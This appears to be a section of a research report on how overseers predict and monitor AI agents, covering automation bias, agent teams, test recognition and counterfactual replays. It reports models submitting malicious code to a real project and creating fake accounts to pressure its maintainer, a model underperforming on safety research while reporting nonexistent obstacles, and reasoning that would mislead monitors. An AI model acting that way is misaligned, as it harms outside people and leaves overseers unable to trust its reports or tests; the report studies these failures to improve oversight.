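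An institution can instead assume that the agent will misbehave and restrict it accordingly. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the institute now holds that its test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Under such restrictions, the overseer has less need to predict what the agent will choose to do, but must still judge what it can do. Many useful jobs also require access to real files, accounts or customers. The need for prediction therefore grows with the agent's permissions and with how hard its actions are to undo.

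Automation bias also makes monitoring less reliable. In a simulated flight task that Linda Skitka and colleagues described in 1999, people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people without one. They missed events that the aid had not pointed out, and sometimes followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. HumanXAI (2026) reports that Melanie Fink, analysing Article 14, also found evidence that automation bias and cognitive limits make human oversight less effective.

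Suppose 50 of 1,000 agent runs involve misconduct. An automatic monitor flags 90% of them, and a careful reader working independently would catch 60%. Together they should miss two (50 × 0.1 × 0.4). If the reader trusts the monitor and opens only the runs it flags, the two will miss five, as many as the monitor would miss alone.

### How far overseers rely on intuition

There is good evidence that members of the public predict an AI system's behaviour from correlations, traits and projection, as people did when they forecast a chatbot's choices in a study by He, Shorrer and Xia. People also use causal models, but they often apply a model of a human being to an AI system.

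There is much less evidence about professional overseers. The Institute's staff are specialists, yet they assumed that alignment training made certain instructions unnecessary. This looks like trait inference, in which they expected the model to behave well in this case because it was generally well behaved. One public failure cannot show how often experts make this mistake, because people don't publish incident reports about correct forecasts.

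### From one agent to a team

Developers mostly test a model as a single agent, but organisations may then run several copies as a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether good conduct by a single agent carries over to teams. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average to at least $1,445. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which mattered more. In another task, they built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation.

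Each team had a manager, which divided up the work, and eight coders, all running on the same model. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how far the average team scored below a single agent.

| Model | Sepsis task (percentage points) | News task (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
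| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

Tests of single agents would not have led an overseer to expect Mythos Preview's 59-point drop. An overseer who had also tested a team on the news task might have expected a drop of about three points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, found fewer harmful results and were less likely to try to fix those they found. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Statistically adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

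The adjustment relies on correlations, and the same behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task. But the researchers also intervened, and when the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, the sepsis score rose by 26 points. Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

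Knowledge of people was useful in this case. Psychologists described diffusion of responsibility among human bystanders in 1968, and an overseer who thought of the team as a human group might have guessed that somebody needed to be in charge of safety. But the same overseer might also have trusted peer review, and could not have predicted that one model would get such different results on two tasks.

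### When training acts on the warning sign

An overseer who reads an agent's written reasoning relies on a correlation between what the agent writes and what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that Google accidentally weakened this correlation in one training run, when a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who assumed that the reasoning was as revealing as before would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites the accident to illustrate why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

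The absence of an admission became a weaker sign of honest work once training had discouraged admissions, just as comments became a weaker sign once an overseer ordered them on every run.

Written reasoning can also mislead without any such accident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) discusses another incident, in which Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning presented its actions as acceptable. A human reviewer who relied on the same reasoning could easily have made the same mistake, so the monitor and reviewer together would have provided less protection than two independent checks.

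### When the agent recognises a test

GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was under evaluation, according to the OpenAI system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). This matters because a test rate mixes two kinds of run:

test rate = a × (rate in recognised tests) + (1 − a) × (rate in unrecognised tests)

Suppose a model recognises 80% of its test runs as tests and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves in 1% of all test runs, its rate in the runs it doesn't recognise is 0.01 / 0.2, or 5%. That is the better forecast for real work, provided the model doesn't mistake real work for a test. If 300 test runs show no misbehaviour, only the 60 that the model didn't recognise are informative. Counting only those 60 raises the highest rate consistent with the results, at 95% confidence, from about 1% to about 5%.

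Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's later models in 1% or less. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of whether it acts as intended (its alignment) in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers therefore cannot say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

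A test can also overstate a model's misconduct if the model recognises that it is in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, and it might act differently if it believed the results were real. But models sometimes make the same claim in real use, and OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation.

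People behave better when somebody is watching, and an artificial agent may likewise behave better when it believes it is being tested. An overseer who considers what the agent believes can anticipate this difference, but a correlational model cannot reveal it if every entry in the record comes from a test.

### Where prediction matters most

These cases show that familiar ways of predicting can fail badly. They don't show how often, because researchers are more likely to study surprising failures than routine successes.

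The argument also depends on new and altered situations being the important ones. They often are, because overseers make their largest decisions when they approve a new model or grant new access. But small errors in routine work can add up. An agent that handles a million routine cases and makes a $100 mistake in 0.1% of them loses $100,000, which is also the expected cost of a 10% chance of losing $1 million through one unusual decision. The argument is strongest for irreversible harm, because an overseer cannot learn from the first few cases.

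Its conclusion applies only to oversight based on intuition. An institution can restrict permissions, use statistical rules and, above all, test its predictions before relying on them.

### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

Counterfactual tests rerun an agent after changing something about its situation, which can separate explanations that fit the original run equally well. The Institute used them to investigate its July incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the attack failed.

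Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. An overseer taking the intentional stance might therefore suppose that it wanted to solve the challenge, believed the people were not real, and would have stopped if it had known they were.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation. On long tasks, models periodically replace the record of their work with a shorter summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. The model then continued its task using simulated tools with no internet access. The researchers ran 25 trials for each of nine amounts of added information. They also asked the model separately whether an attack would be within the scope of the test and whether it would harm a real person.

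With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 trials. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 3% to 31%, but the drop from 25 to 3 is far too large to be due to chance.

A mistaken belief about the maintainer therefore cannot be the whole explanation. An overseer who asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have received the right answer but still made the wrong forecast. Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' stated probabilities predict their decisions well, but they studied single decisions, whereas Mythos 5 was in the middle of a long task.

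The other models showed similar gaps, though less consistently. Six of the seven in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The gap was clear in just three when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whichever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. For example, it often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants have the same file, so it is poor evidence either way. The researchers found clearly invalid arguments only in support of the view that the maintainer was simulated.

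The models may also not have considered the issue at all. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real harm. An overseer would respond differently to these two explanations. Prompting a model to consider who might be hurt could help if it had overlooked the issue, but a model that reasons towards the convenient answer might produce another excuse.

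Replays can also separate the model's effect on behaviour from the situation's, which readers of the assigned Castro essays could not do for the writers. Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the incident. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. So the model made a large difference, but the situation probably contributed too, because the Institute had set up the challenge wrongly and left it without an apparent solution.

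A test is more informative if it shows why a model didn't misbehave. In the 100 simulated challenges, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code. But GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's was mostly about harm or the limits of the task. An overseer should therefore expect GPT-5.5's rate of attempts to rise more if the obstacles disappear, though this prediction depends on how accurately the written reasoning reflects why each model made no attempt. OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did attempt delivery, in 7% and 32% of runs.

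Counterfactual tests can reveal problems that no single run shows. OpenAI researchers, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, noticed that Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles when it worked on safety research. They gave it matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as work on making models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria under the safety description and about 16% under the other. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment, and in most sessions the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse.

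Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. A human colleague given the same instruction would probably do better work, so an overseer relying on projection could have made the problem worse by giving that instruction. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, thinks the model may regard such tasks as dubious but not want to refuse openly, though he says there is no evidence of a strategy.

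Such tests cover only the changes that someone thinks to make. An agent may also recognise that a test is simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for this reason. Rerunning an agent is still the most direct way to learn what a change does, especially since the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tried did not help predict the results.

### Codes of conduct

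Developers can make agents easier to predict by publishing rules and training the agents to follow them. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which THE Journal describes in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. If a coding agent followed this code, an overseer could predict, without imagining what a human programmer would do, that the agent would report that a test was impossible to pass and leave the test file alone.

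Microsoft had not used the draft code in training when it published the document, and plans to use a revised version from 2027. It is therefore unknown how well the code helps people predict an agent's behaviour. An overseer could measure this as Chen and colleagues did for explanations, by listing varied situations in which the code implies a definite action and counting how often the agent takes that action.

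Asking an agent questions is not an adequate check, as the Mythos 5 replay shows. Mythos 5 could say that the attack was wrong and still carry it out, so an overseer has to check a code against the agent's conduct in long and difficult tasks.

The experiment with teams provides some evidence that written rules change conduct. In one version of the sepsis task, the manager wrote a safety specification and shared it with the coders. The specification alone raised the safety score by 15 points, although the agents did not test the finished program more often. Combining the specification with a coder responsible for safety raised the score by 32 points, compared with 26 for the responsible coder alone. Written rules may therefore work best when someone is also responsible for checking the result against them.

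A published code also helps overseers recognise misconduct. Article 14 calls for them to detect unexpected performance, and a clear rule gives them a common standard for what to expect.

### Training the overseers

Experience with AI does not seem to be enough to make people good at predicting it, judging by the frequent users in He and colleagues' study. Telling overseers about automation bias may not be enough either, because people who learned how many of Milgram's participants had obeyed still expected to stop early themselves.

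Better training for overseers needs research on people as well as on models. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda proposes trials of different procedures for human auditors, who may have to look for suspicious activity in code they have never seen. It asks how to keep auditors attentive when almost everything they read is fine. It also asks whether judgements improve when people discuss them, take more time or give more weight to confident colleagues, and whether people with AI assistance ignore it or follow it uncritically. These are mostly questions for future research, so people designing courses for overseers have little direct evidence to rely on yet.

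An institution can mix known bad runs into the reviewers' work. Reviewers then see failures more often, and the institution learns how many they catch. If they catch 28 of 40 planted cases, their detection rate is about 70%. If they also find seven real cases, the true number is probably about ten. This calculation works only if the planted cases are as hard to spot as the real ones.

### Scoring the predictions

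Overseers can also learn which of their theories to trust by writing down probabilities before a test. Suppose one overseer thought that Mythos 5 had attacked only because it took the maintainer for a simulation, and forecast a 10% chance of attack in each trial with the added information. A second overseer thought that the model would finish whatever it had started, and forecast 90%. Both then made the same forecasts for the trials that also included the instruction not to attack. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would have been:

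| Trials | Attacks | Forecast of 10% | Forecast of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 additions | 25 of 25 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 16 additions and an instruction not to attack | 3 of 25 | 0.11 | 0.71 |

The second overseer would have looked excellent after the first set of trials and very poor after the second. Neither theory predicts both results, so both overseers would have had good reason to look for a different theory.

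Scores for new and altered situations should be kept separate from scores for routine work. An overseer with a Brier score of 0.01 on 950 routine runs and 0.40 on 50 unusual ones has an overall score of about 0.03, which hides the poor forecasts. Each score should also be compared with the score of a simple statistical rule.

Overseers' forecasts are also hard to score because their decisions affect which outcomes they see. An overseer who blocks every run that looks dangerous never learns how many would have been harmless. An institution can reduce this problem by running a random sample of the blocked tasks in an environment where the agent cannot affect anyone outside, and scoring the forecasts against what the agent does there. The results will be less reliable if the agent recognises the environment as a test, so the institution should record how often the agent appears to do so.
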